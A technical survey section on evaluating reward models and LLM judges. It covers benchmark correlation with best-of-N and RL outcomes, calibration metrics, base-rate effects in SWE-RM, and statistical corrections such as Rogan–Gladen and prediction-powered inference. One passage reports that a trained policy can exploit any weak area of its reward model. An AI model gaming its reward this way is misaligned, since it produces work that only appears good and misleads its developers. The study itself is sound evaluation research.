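A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts fairly well how good it is at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests, including mathematics, factual questions and code. A model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger models' answers varied too little for selection to matter much.

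Benchmark scores are less closely linked to how well reward models work in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models built from the Tulu family and trained on similar prompts all raised that average to about 60, whether they had scored 50% or 69% on RewardBench 2. Three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, at 69 to 73%, and picked the best answers in best-of-16 selection, but training with them raised Tulu's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model.

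Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each choose training pairs from 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set of pairs, and Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the results. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B rated 38 points above the original, enough to win about 55% of comparisons with it. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original, including the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest reward model in the test.

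Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. The best predictor of the results was a reward model's accuracy on human votes, especially in the categories where it did worst. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any weak area of its reward model during training. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, but they compared more than 70 combinations of measure and test set on only nine reward models. The best combinations would probably show weaker correlations on new reward models.

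Both training experiments used only scalar reward models, so they don't show how well a judge's benchmark score predicts its value in training. The lost ranking lead reported in *RRC* suggests that benchmark scores are a weaker predictor for judges that compare answers. Ties are another problem, because many reinforcement-learning methods learn from differences between the rewards for answers to the same prompt. If a judge outputs "yes" for every answer, those methods learn nothing from that prompt, even if every verdict is correct.

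## Can the scores be read as probabilities?

A developer might expect about 84 of every 100 answers with a verdict probability of 0.84 to be good. Calibration measures whether this expectation holds. Pairwise accuracy and AUC cannot measure this because they depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration matters whenever a developer uses the size of a score, for example to set a pass mark or to decide which answers a person should check.

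### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by score, then compares each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are good. Suppose a grader scores 100 answers:

| Scores in the bin | Answers | Average score | Share good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

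ECE is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin, which here is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. It ignores the direction of the gaps, so it doesn't show that this grader is overconfident at both ends, with its lowest scores too low and its highest scores too high.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. If every answer in a bin has the same score s, and a share q of them are good, the bin's average is

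(s − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the calibration error. The second term remains even when s equals q, because the score does not separate the good answers in the bin from the bad ones. In the example, the two terms average 0.025 and 0.209, which add up to a Brier score of 0.234.

A grader can do very well on one measure and badly on another. The table compares three graders on 50 good and 50 bad answers.

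| Grader | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every good answer 0.95 and every bad one 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Gives every answer 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives 0.80 to a half that is 80% good, 0.20 to a half that is 20% good | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

The grader in the first row ranks perfectly, so it would always pick a good answer in best-of-N sampling if there were one. But it gives answers that are always bad a 65% chance of being good. The grader in the second row has an ECE of zero but is useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns about this weakness of ECE. Because of it, ECE needs to be used with a ranking measure.

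Park and colleagues also show what poor calibration can cost. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

A developer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success would generate 5 attempts if the grader estimates p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, at 0.5. If p is really 0.2, the developer needs 14 attempts, and 5 give only a 67% chance. A grader that ranked every problem correctly by difficulty could still make this mistake.

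### One score or a difference between two

The Bradley-Terry loss trains a scalar reward model to use the gap between two answers' scores to predict the probability that people prefer one to the other. A single score does not give the probability that an answer is good, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. Lowering every score for a prompt by 3 points, for example, could change the logistic value of one answer's score from 0.88 to 0.27 without changing any predicted preference.

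The two probabilities also have different base rates. Any pair can appear in either order, so the first answer wins half the time across both orders. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore counts every pair both ways when it measures ECE. If the preferred answer always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin, and even a well-calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. But the proportion of single answers that are good depends on the prompts and on the model that wrote the answers.

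Even the pair probability can be inaccurate on new data, although the model was trained on comparisons. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens in favor of the preferred text, so a model that fits its training pairs too closely becomes overconfident.

### Measurements of reward models

*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, tests the pair probability without rescaling the scores. It covers reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained using several methods, including one that averages the scores of 20 reward heads. Most had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10 on RewardBench. The smallest models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when they clearly favoured one answer.

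These figures may be better than an ordinary reward model would achieve, because the researchers chose only among training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out data, and because averaging several heads tends to moderate extreme scores. The result shows that pair probabilities can be fairly accurate when developers select for calibration, but it provides no evidence about single scores.

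*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also measured the pair probability, but rescaled the scores first. Its reward model learned from users' follow-up messages in real conversations. A language model had sorted these messages into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. For each answer, the reward model predicts the chance of exceeding each of the first three levels. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of those chances, so chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 give a score of 2.8.

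Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two scores into a confidence using sigmoid(a × gap + b), fitting a and b to half of the RM-Bench pairs in which both answers have the same style. On the other half, WildReward's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028, compared with 0.088 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. These figures measure how well each model's gaps can predict accuracy after a correction fitted to the same benchmark, not whether the raw scores are calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether such corrections carry over from one task to another.

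The gaps help predict accuracy even without the correction. WildReward was right on 77 to 78% of these pairs, depending on the model's size. It was right on 87% of the half with the widest gaps, which implies about 67 to 70% on the other half. A developer could send the pairs with narrower gaps to a stronger grader.

In a separate test on 948 single answers, WildReward distinguished answers that users liked from answers they disliked better than several reward models trained on pairs did. Peng and colleagues describe this as evidence of calibration across prompts, but they measured AUC, which doesn't test whether a score gives the chance that an answer is good. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if they were all squeezed between 2.8 and 2.9 in the same order. WildReward also had an advantage because the test answers and labels came from the same source and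 process as its training data.

WildReward's score can be read as a probability. In the example above, 0.7 is the predicted chance that the user will react positively. Peng and colleagues do not report how accurate these predictions are. They also left unclear reactions out of the training data, and about 82% of follow-up messages in their sample expressed no view of the answer. The 0.7 therefore applies to users who react clearly and may not hold for users in general.

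*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* comes closest to testing single scores. Its ordinal model rates one answer from 1 to 9, using the language model's probabilities for the nine digits. To test calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into three tiers (bad, normal and good) and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

| Model, 32B | Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench | ECE for tiers |
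|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 without further training | not reported | 0.267 |
| Trained on preferences | 91.3% | 0.106 |
| Trained on preferences and tier labels | 88.9% | 0.052 |

Adding tier labels, which describe single answers, halved the ECE but lowered pairwise accuracy by 2.4 points. The researchers did not rescale the ratings after training. However, they did not measure ECE for a reward head, so the drop from 0.267 shows an improvement over an untrained judge but not how much worse a Bradley-Terry model would have done.

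In another test, on 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers, the model trained with tier labels mostly scored the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3. Extreme scores suit such clear cases, but borderline answers would be a harder test of calibration.

### Verdict probabilities, votes and stated confidence

A judge's bare "yes" doesn't show how confident the judge is. If a developer treats "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the share of wrong verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) instead uses the verdict probability as its baseline, because a sampled verdict discards most of the information.

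Sampling a one-word judge repeatedly and taking the share of "yes" votes doesn't fix bad calibration, because that share only estimates the judge's verdict probability, including any error in it. Using few votes also adds noise. With a verdict probability of 0.84, for example, using ten votes instead of the probability itself raises the expected Brier score by 0.84 × 0.16 / 10, or about 0.013. A judge that makes the same mistake every time will be unanimous but wrong, so agreement between votes measures consistency rather than accuracy.

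Asking the judge to write down a probability can give a more useful number than reading its token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the two on 490 pairs of answers. The average gap per bin was 0.12 for written probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Token probabilities below 0.2 that the first answer would win averaged 0.03, but that answer won 31% of the time. Written probabilities in the same range averaged 0.17, and the answer won 12% of the time.

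Answers with a written probability of 0.6 to 0.8 still won only 46% of the time, less often than answers with a written probability of 0.4 to 0.6 (53%). The averages of 0.12 and 0.27 weight every bin equally, however few pairs it contains, so they are not directly comparable with ECE. This judge compared answers, so the advantage of written probabilities may not carry over to yes/no questions about single answers.

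Most of the measured errors are toward overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined the problem in 14 models on JudgeBench, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes it as systematic. The amount of overconfidence varies greatly between models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested typed decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, on pairs of answers. On one test set, their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst, Solar, had an average confidence of 90% but was right 67% of the time. This 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of its ECE, so Solar was overconfident almost throughout.

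These models were well calibrated, but irrelevant cues, such as an appeal to authority or the order of the answers, still affected them. For four of the cues, the typical model's probability changed by more than 0.10 while its verdict stayed the same on 19 to 24% of prompts. A test that records only verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would change the reward if a developer used the probability in training.

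### Does reasoning push the probability towards 0 or 1?

Once a judge has written an analysis, its verdict probability mostly reflects that analysis. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) ran into this problem when it used token probabilities to check whether judges had nearly chosen "conflicting", one of four possible verdicts on the evidence. It measured the probabilities after the judge's written reasoning and concluded that the verdict token only copied a decision already made in the text. A tiny probability for "conflicting" therefore did not mean that the judge had never considered it.

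Extreme probabilities can also occur without reasoning. In an earlier attempt, the same researchers told the judge to reply with a single letter. The three verdicts it did not choose had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, so each had a probability of less than one in 20 billion. Punctuation marks and fragments of text were more likely than those verdicts.

Extreme probabilities can be well calibrated. If every verdict probability is close to 0 or 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) is close to the error rate, as it is for bare verdicts. A reasoning judge with such probabilities that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.10, while a one-word judge with an average confidence of 90% that is right 67% of the time would have an ECE of at least 0.23. Reasoning can therefore lower ECE by making the judge more accurate, but readers still can't tell from a single score whether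 that verdict is wrong.

Direct comparisons are scarce. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) found higher ECE in reasoning models than in chat models on questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.188, and its reasoning counterpart QVQ-72B had 0.325. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, and these two also differ in their training. The result makes it plausible that reasoning causes overconfidence in judges, but does not show that it does.

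### SWE-RM: equal at selection, different in training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration in a judge, also called SWE-RM, that grades coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software problem over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. The judge reads the log of a whole run and the final code change, then answers in one word whether the agent resolved the request. Its score is the verdict probability. The researchers labeled the training runs with tests that failed on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed.

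They evaluated the judge on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by people. An agent attempted each problem 32 times, and the judge picked the run with the highest score. Two early versions of the judge improved the agent's success rate by almost the same amount:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed runs in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
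| Agents that produced the runs | Several | One outside model |
| Sources of the tasks | Several | One |
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B | |
| ECE | One third of B's | |
| Reinforcement learning with its scores | Steady improvement | Collapse |

Selection uses only the highest of the 32 scores. Version B could give many failed runs high scores without harming selection, as long as a successful run scored higher. Reinforcement learning uses every score, so each misplaced score affects training. When Shum and colleagues plotted the scores for eight randomly chosen problems, version A's scores for successful and failed runs were well separated, while version B's overlapped.

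Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUC and calibration matter for training, but the case for AUC is stronger. They argue mathematically that calibrated scores produce the same average update as true success labels, but this does not follow from calibration alone. A judge that gives every run the agent's average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet it rewards success and failure equally, so the agent learns nothing. Their training algorithm, GSPO, also compares each reward with the average for other runs on the same problem, so adding 0.2 to every score would change the ECE but not the training. Version B's poor separation of good runs from bad is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than its ECE, but the two versions differ in both, so the experiment cannot confirm this.

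Another experiment has the same limitation. Shum and colleagues trained agents with four kinds of reward: test results, SWE-RM's scores, a combination of the two, and scores from another judge trained on only 5,000 examples. This judge was about as good as SWE-RM at selection but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent trained with its scores solved 15.0% of the tasks, compared with 31.3% for SWE-RM's scores, 30.0% for test results, and 32.5% for the combination.

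Under the combined reward, a run that passes the tests earns 1 plus SWE-RM's score, and a completed run that fails them earns only the score. A passing run so never earns less than a failing one, and the score distinguishes between runs with the same test result. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained with this reward had a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% when trained with tests alone.

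A good AUC does not guarantee good selection either. On runs by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an older judge called the SWE-Gym verifier had an AUC of 0.776, almost the same as SWE-RM's 0.783. But the runs picked by the older judge succeeded 51.2% of the time, no better than runs picked at random (51.6%), while those picked by SWE-RM succeeded 62.0% of the time. This may be partly because Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all 16,000 runs together. A judge can then score well by recognising easy problems, which does not help it choose between runs on the same problem. The older judge also reads at most 32,000 tokens, and in a test of SWE-RM, that limit excluded seven runs out of eight.

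### How training data changed the calibration

More training data made the scores much better calibrated. With 500 examples, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. The judges' ability to select good runs stopped improving much earlier, at about 25,000 examples. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes did worse when they had more runs to choose from, because a larger set is more likely to include a failed run with a score high enough to be chosen.

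Shum and colleagues then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed runs. They tested each judge on two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successful to failed | Share successful | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
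| 1:2 | 33% | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

Between the first and last rows, ECE more than quadrupled for both agents, while AUC fell by less than 0.03. The success rate after selection also hardly changed, staying between 60.2% and 62.0% for Flash. A developer who looked only at ranking would have little reason to prefer one ratio to another.

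### Why a yes/no score carries the training base rate

The main reason for this pattern is probably that a judge trained on yes/no labels learns how common "yes" is. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a run is successful are the sum of two terms:

log-odds = log(P(run | success) / P(run | failure)) + log(share successful / share failed)

The first term is the evidence in the run, and the second is the base rate, which the judge learns from its training data. If the judge grades a set of runs with a different success rate, the second term is wrong by the same amount for every run. This moves all the probabilities in the same direction but doesn't change the ranking.

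Flash succeeded in 51.6% of single runs, while 11% of runs succeed in training data with a 1:8 ratio of successes to failures. The odds of success are 0.516 / 0.484 ≈ 1.07 in the test and 1/8 = 0.125 in training, so the judge's odds would be too low by a factor of about 8.5. If a run has an 80% chance of success, its odds are 4, and the judge would give it odds of 4 / 8.5 ≈ 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

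The same reasoning explains why the 1:8 judge did worse on Max, which succeeded in 67% of single runs, than on Flash. A judge that gave every run a score of 0.11, the base rate in its training data, would have an ECE of 0.41 on Flash and 0.56 on Max. The measured values were not much lower, at 0.349 and 0.541.

Base rates do not explain all the results in the table. Flash succeeded about half the time, so a ratio of 1:1 should have suited it best, but 2:1 gave a lower ECE. For both agents, 1:4 also did better than 1:2. The choice of training tasks also had effects that are hard to predict. The ECE on Flash was 0.076 with tasks from SWE-rebench and 0.033 with tasks from SWE-smith, but it rose to 0.138 when the two were combined.

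Shum and colleagues adopted the 2:1 ratio of successful to failed runs for the final SWE-RM, but the best ratio probably depends on the agent. The 2:1 ratio almost exactly matches Max's own success rate. SWE-RM had an ECE of 0.047 on Max and 0.051 on Flash, but 0.080 on OpenHands-LM-32B, a weaker agent that reached only 48.8% even after selection.

Park and colleagues found a similar problem in process reward models, which score partly finished solutions to mathematics problems. They read each score as the chance that a language model would reach the right answer from that point, and checked the scores by having the model finish each solution many times. The scores were often too high, especially for weaker models and harder problems. A process reward model's input does not identify which model will complete the solution, so one score cannot be right for both a strong model and a weak one.

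Reinforcement learning changes the base rate of success while the judge is in use. Suppose a judge is calibrated for an agent that succeeds half the time, and training raises the agent's success rate to 70%. If successful runs and failed runs each look the same as before, a run that the judge scores at 0.50 now has a 70% chance of being successful.

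## How can a small set of human labels correct a grader?

A grader can put answers in roughly the right order and still be badly wrong about how many of them are good. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 human ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. The raters reported experience in the relevant occupation and scored answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means good enough to use without edits. All 33 set-ups ordered the answers better than chance. But the raters accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the set-ups' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

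A developer can use human labels to turn each score into a probability, which helps decide what to do with a single answer. To report how good a model is overall, the developer only needs to correct the judge's pass rate and doesn't have to find out which verdicts were wrong.

### From scores to probabilities

Platt scaling puts each score through a straight line and then the logistic function, as *MLPlatt* (2026) describes it:

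probability = sigmoid(a × score + b)

The developer has people label some answers as good or bad, then chooses the a and b that make those labels most probable. Suppose this gives a = 0.8 and b = −1.6 for a scalar reward model. An answer that scores 3.2 then has a 72% chance of being good, and one that scores 1.1 has a 33% chance. For a yes/no judge, the score is the log-odds of "yes". An a below 1 makes an overconfident judge's probabilities less extreme, and b can correct a base rate that the judge learned from its training data.

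Isotonic regression fits the labels without assuming a fixed curve. It sorts the labelled answers by score, from lowest to highest, and gives each one its label as a starting value, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the method merges the two and gives them the average of their labels. It keeps merging neighbours this way until the values never fall as the score rises.

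| Answer, lowest score first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Answer 3 is good and answer 4 is bad, so both get 0.50. Answer 7 is bad, so it merges with answers 5 and 6, and all three get 0.67. No other non-decreasing sequence has a smaller squared error. The fitted probabilities also have the same average as the labels, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes. Here half the answers are good, and the fitted probabilities average 0.50.

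Platt scaling assumes that the log-odds of a good answer rise in a straight line with the score. Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of a good answer never falls as the score rises, but it needs more labels. In the table, for example, it gives answer 8 a probability of 100% based on one label. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several methods on combined scores from panels of judges and found that isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took few distinct values, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default.

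When the judge outputs only "yes" or "no", both methods give the same result, which is the share of good answers among the "yes" verdicts and among the "no" verdicts. For the judge in the 200-answer example, these shares are 140 / 160 = 87.5% and 10 / 40 = 25%.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied isotonic regression to three judges that had marked diagnoses more strictly than doctors did. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate model for each judge and each of four qualities. The judges' average scores then matched the experts', but the range of scores shrank because every score rose and none could exceed the maximum of 5.

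If a report uses a pass mark, matching the grader's average rating to the human average is not enough. In Lyu and Thompson's study, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings averaged only 0.12 points above the workers', yet it accepted 78% of the answers. Its ratings were bunched near the pass mark, so a small shift in ratings could change the result for many answers.

### Why the ranking does not improve

Neither method can rank a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, as long as a is positive in Platt scaling. Platt scaling does not change pairwise accuracy, AUC or the best-of-N choice. Isotonic regression can create ties, such as the one between answers 5, 6 and 7. These ties raise AUC from 0.75 to 0.84 on the eight labelled answers, but only because the method used those same labels to merge answers that were in the wrong order. It has no labels for new answers, so the gain may not carry over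 to them.

A calibrated grader can have accurate averages but still be poor at telling answers apart. Lyu and Thompson removed most of the average error by calibrating their judges, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Some of the unexplained variation is disagreement between workers, since each answer had only one rating.

Calibration can improve the ranking if it uses information beyond the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* added answer length, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality, and this made the ranking more accurate. Calibration can also use verdicts from other judges.

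### Several judges and few labels

In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) studied how to combine seven judges when human labels are scarce. On three of their four datasets, each judge compared two answers and replied "A", "B" or "tie". On the fourth, SummEval, each judge rated summaries from 1 to 5.

The most flexible method is a table with a separate probability for every combination of verdicts. It can capture, for example, that two judges are reliable only when they disagree with a third. But seven judges with three possible verdicts produce 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the researchers had at most 800 labels. A combination with no labels gets the overall average. The alternative is to combine the verdicts into one number, using equal weights or weights learned from the labels, and then calibrate that number.

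The single-number methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, which covered different datasets and numbers of labels. In 11 of the 16, the difference was too large to put down to chance. These are the mean squared errors with the most labels:

| Method | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Plain average, then isotonic | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
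| Learned weights, then isotonic | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Table of combinations | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.233 |

A plain average was enough on RewardBench and, by a tiny margin, on Arena100K. On LLMBar, which tests instruction following, it was barely better than giving every pair a probability of 0.5, which would produce an error of 0.25. Equal weights probably gave the weaker judges too much influence there, since learned weights reduced the error to 0.184. The table did well partly because it could drop judges, and it kept about two to four of the seven on average.

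The table did clearly better on simulated data in which the label depended on a six-way interaction between the judges' outputs, which no weighted average can represent. With 16 labels, 77% of the test cases had a combination of outputs that was missing from the table. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 with enough labels. Zhu and colleagues found little sign of such interactions in the real datasets. Even when they used the test labels to choose the best table, it did not materially beat the best single-number method.

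### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's pass rate mixes correct acceptances with false ones. Let sensitivity be the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity the share of bad answers that it rejects. Then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

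and solving for it gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

The judge in the 200-answer example has a sensitivity of 140 / 150 = 0.933 and a specificity of 30 / 50 = 0.60. If it then passes 70% of a new batch of 1,000 answers without human labels, the estimated true share of good answers is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.533, or about 56%. The judge's pass rate is about 14 points too high because it accepts 40% of bad answers. If more than about 86% of the answers were good, the pass rate would be too low, because the judge would reject more good answers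 than it accepted bad ones.

The 56% is much less certain than a pass rate from 1,000 answers looks. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate, where n is the number of new answers and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of labelled good and bad answers:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m_bad + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m_good] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

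In the example, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from measuring specificity on only 50 bad answers. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, the margin would be 11 points.

A poor judge makes the estimate useless because the formula divides by the square of the denominator. The table varies only the specificity, keeping the true rate at 56%, the sensitivity at 0.933 and the numbers of answers as before.

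| Specificity | Denominator | Observed pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 57% | ±6 points |
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 70% | ±13 points |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 83% | ±28 points |
| 0.17 | 0.10 | 89% | ±54 points |

If people instead labelled 200 answers from the new batch, the margin of error would be 7 points without a judge. If half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that the judge must be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the same labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier test. The correction is more useful when a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them on many batches.

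### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on part of the new batch and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to make the estimate more precise:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose people label 200 of the new answers and pass 57%, while the judge passes 71% of the same 200 and 70% of 1,000 others. The judge's verdicts suggest the labelled sample is slightly better than the rest of the batch. With λ = 1, the estimate is 57% + (70% − 71%) = 56%. The judge's leniency cancels because it raises both of the judge's pass rates.

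The original method uses λ = 1, and a later version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best value when there are n labelled and N unlabelled answers:

λ = covariance of label and verdict / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the verdicts]

If the true rate is 56% and the judge's error rates are as before, the best λ is 0.131 / (1.2 × 0.21), or about 0.52. The margin of error is then 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the labels alone and 6.7 with λ = 1. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the labels, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the human pass rate. A bad judge therefore wastes computation but doesn't ruin the estimate, whereas in the error-rate correction it can, by making the denominator small.

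### A limit on the labels saved

Even unlimited verdicts can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between label and verdict. In the example ρ² is one third, so 200 labels combined with verdicts can give an estimate at most as precise as 300 labels alone.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. Suppose the model's answers and the judge's verdicts are each right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects some good ones, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. In the worst case, the judge says "yes" to everything, which also gives 90% agreement but saves no labels.

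Savings were often smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never reached two. Using the judge's probability instead of its verdict raised the factor, but it still stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Lyu and Thompson likewise found only small gains from prediction-powered inference.

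The limit depends on whether the judge is better than the model it grades, so newer judges do not remove it if the models they grade also improve. It loosens when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could make each human label worth up to four. The proof covers only methods that assume nothing about how the judge errs on the new model. Reusing old error rates can save more labels, but those rates may no longer apply.

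### What breaks a correction

If the share of good answers changes between batches, the error-rate correction still works as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad answers each stay the same. Lee and colleagues confirm this in simulations. Prediction-powered inference then fails if the labels come from the old batch. In the example, people passed 75% of the old answers and the judge passed 80%, so the estimate for the new batch, where the judge passed 70%, would be 70% + 75% − 80% = 65% instead of 56%.

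Calibrated probabilities are also wrong for the new batch, because they reflect the old base rate. A "yes" that meant an 87.5% chance of a good answer in the old batch means a 75% chance in the new one. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct Platt scaling by changing b, in this case by log(0.5625 / 0.4375) − log(0.75 / 0.25), or −0.85.

A grader's error rates can change when it grades a new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for biology.

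| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology | Interval, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | −0.9 | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

In biology, the denominator was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models divides the raw difference by one denominator, which cannot correct its sign. Here it made a wrong result look stronger. Using separate error rates gave an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference gave the correct sign but overstated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator for each model before sharing a correction, but this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

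Trained judges also lose accuracy as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to competition mathematics problems. The training answers came from older models that solved 17 to 26% of the problems. When the judges were tested on answers from mostly newer models that solved 42 to 50%, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

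Some of that fall may only mean that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Comparing retrained judges with the originals gives cleaner evidence because both are tested on the same answers. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on the older ones. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions absent from their training data than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points.

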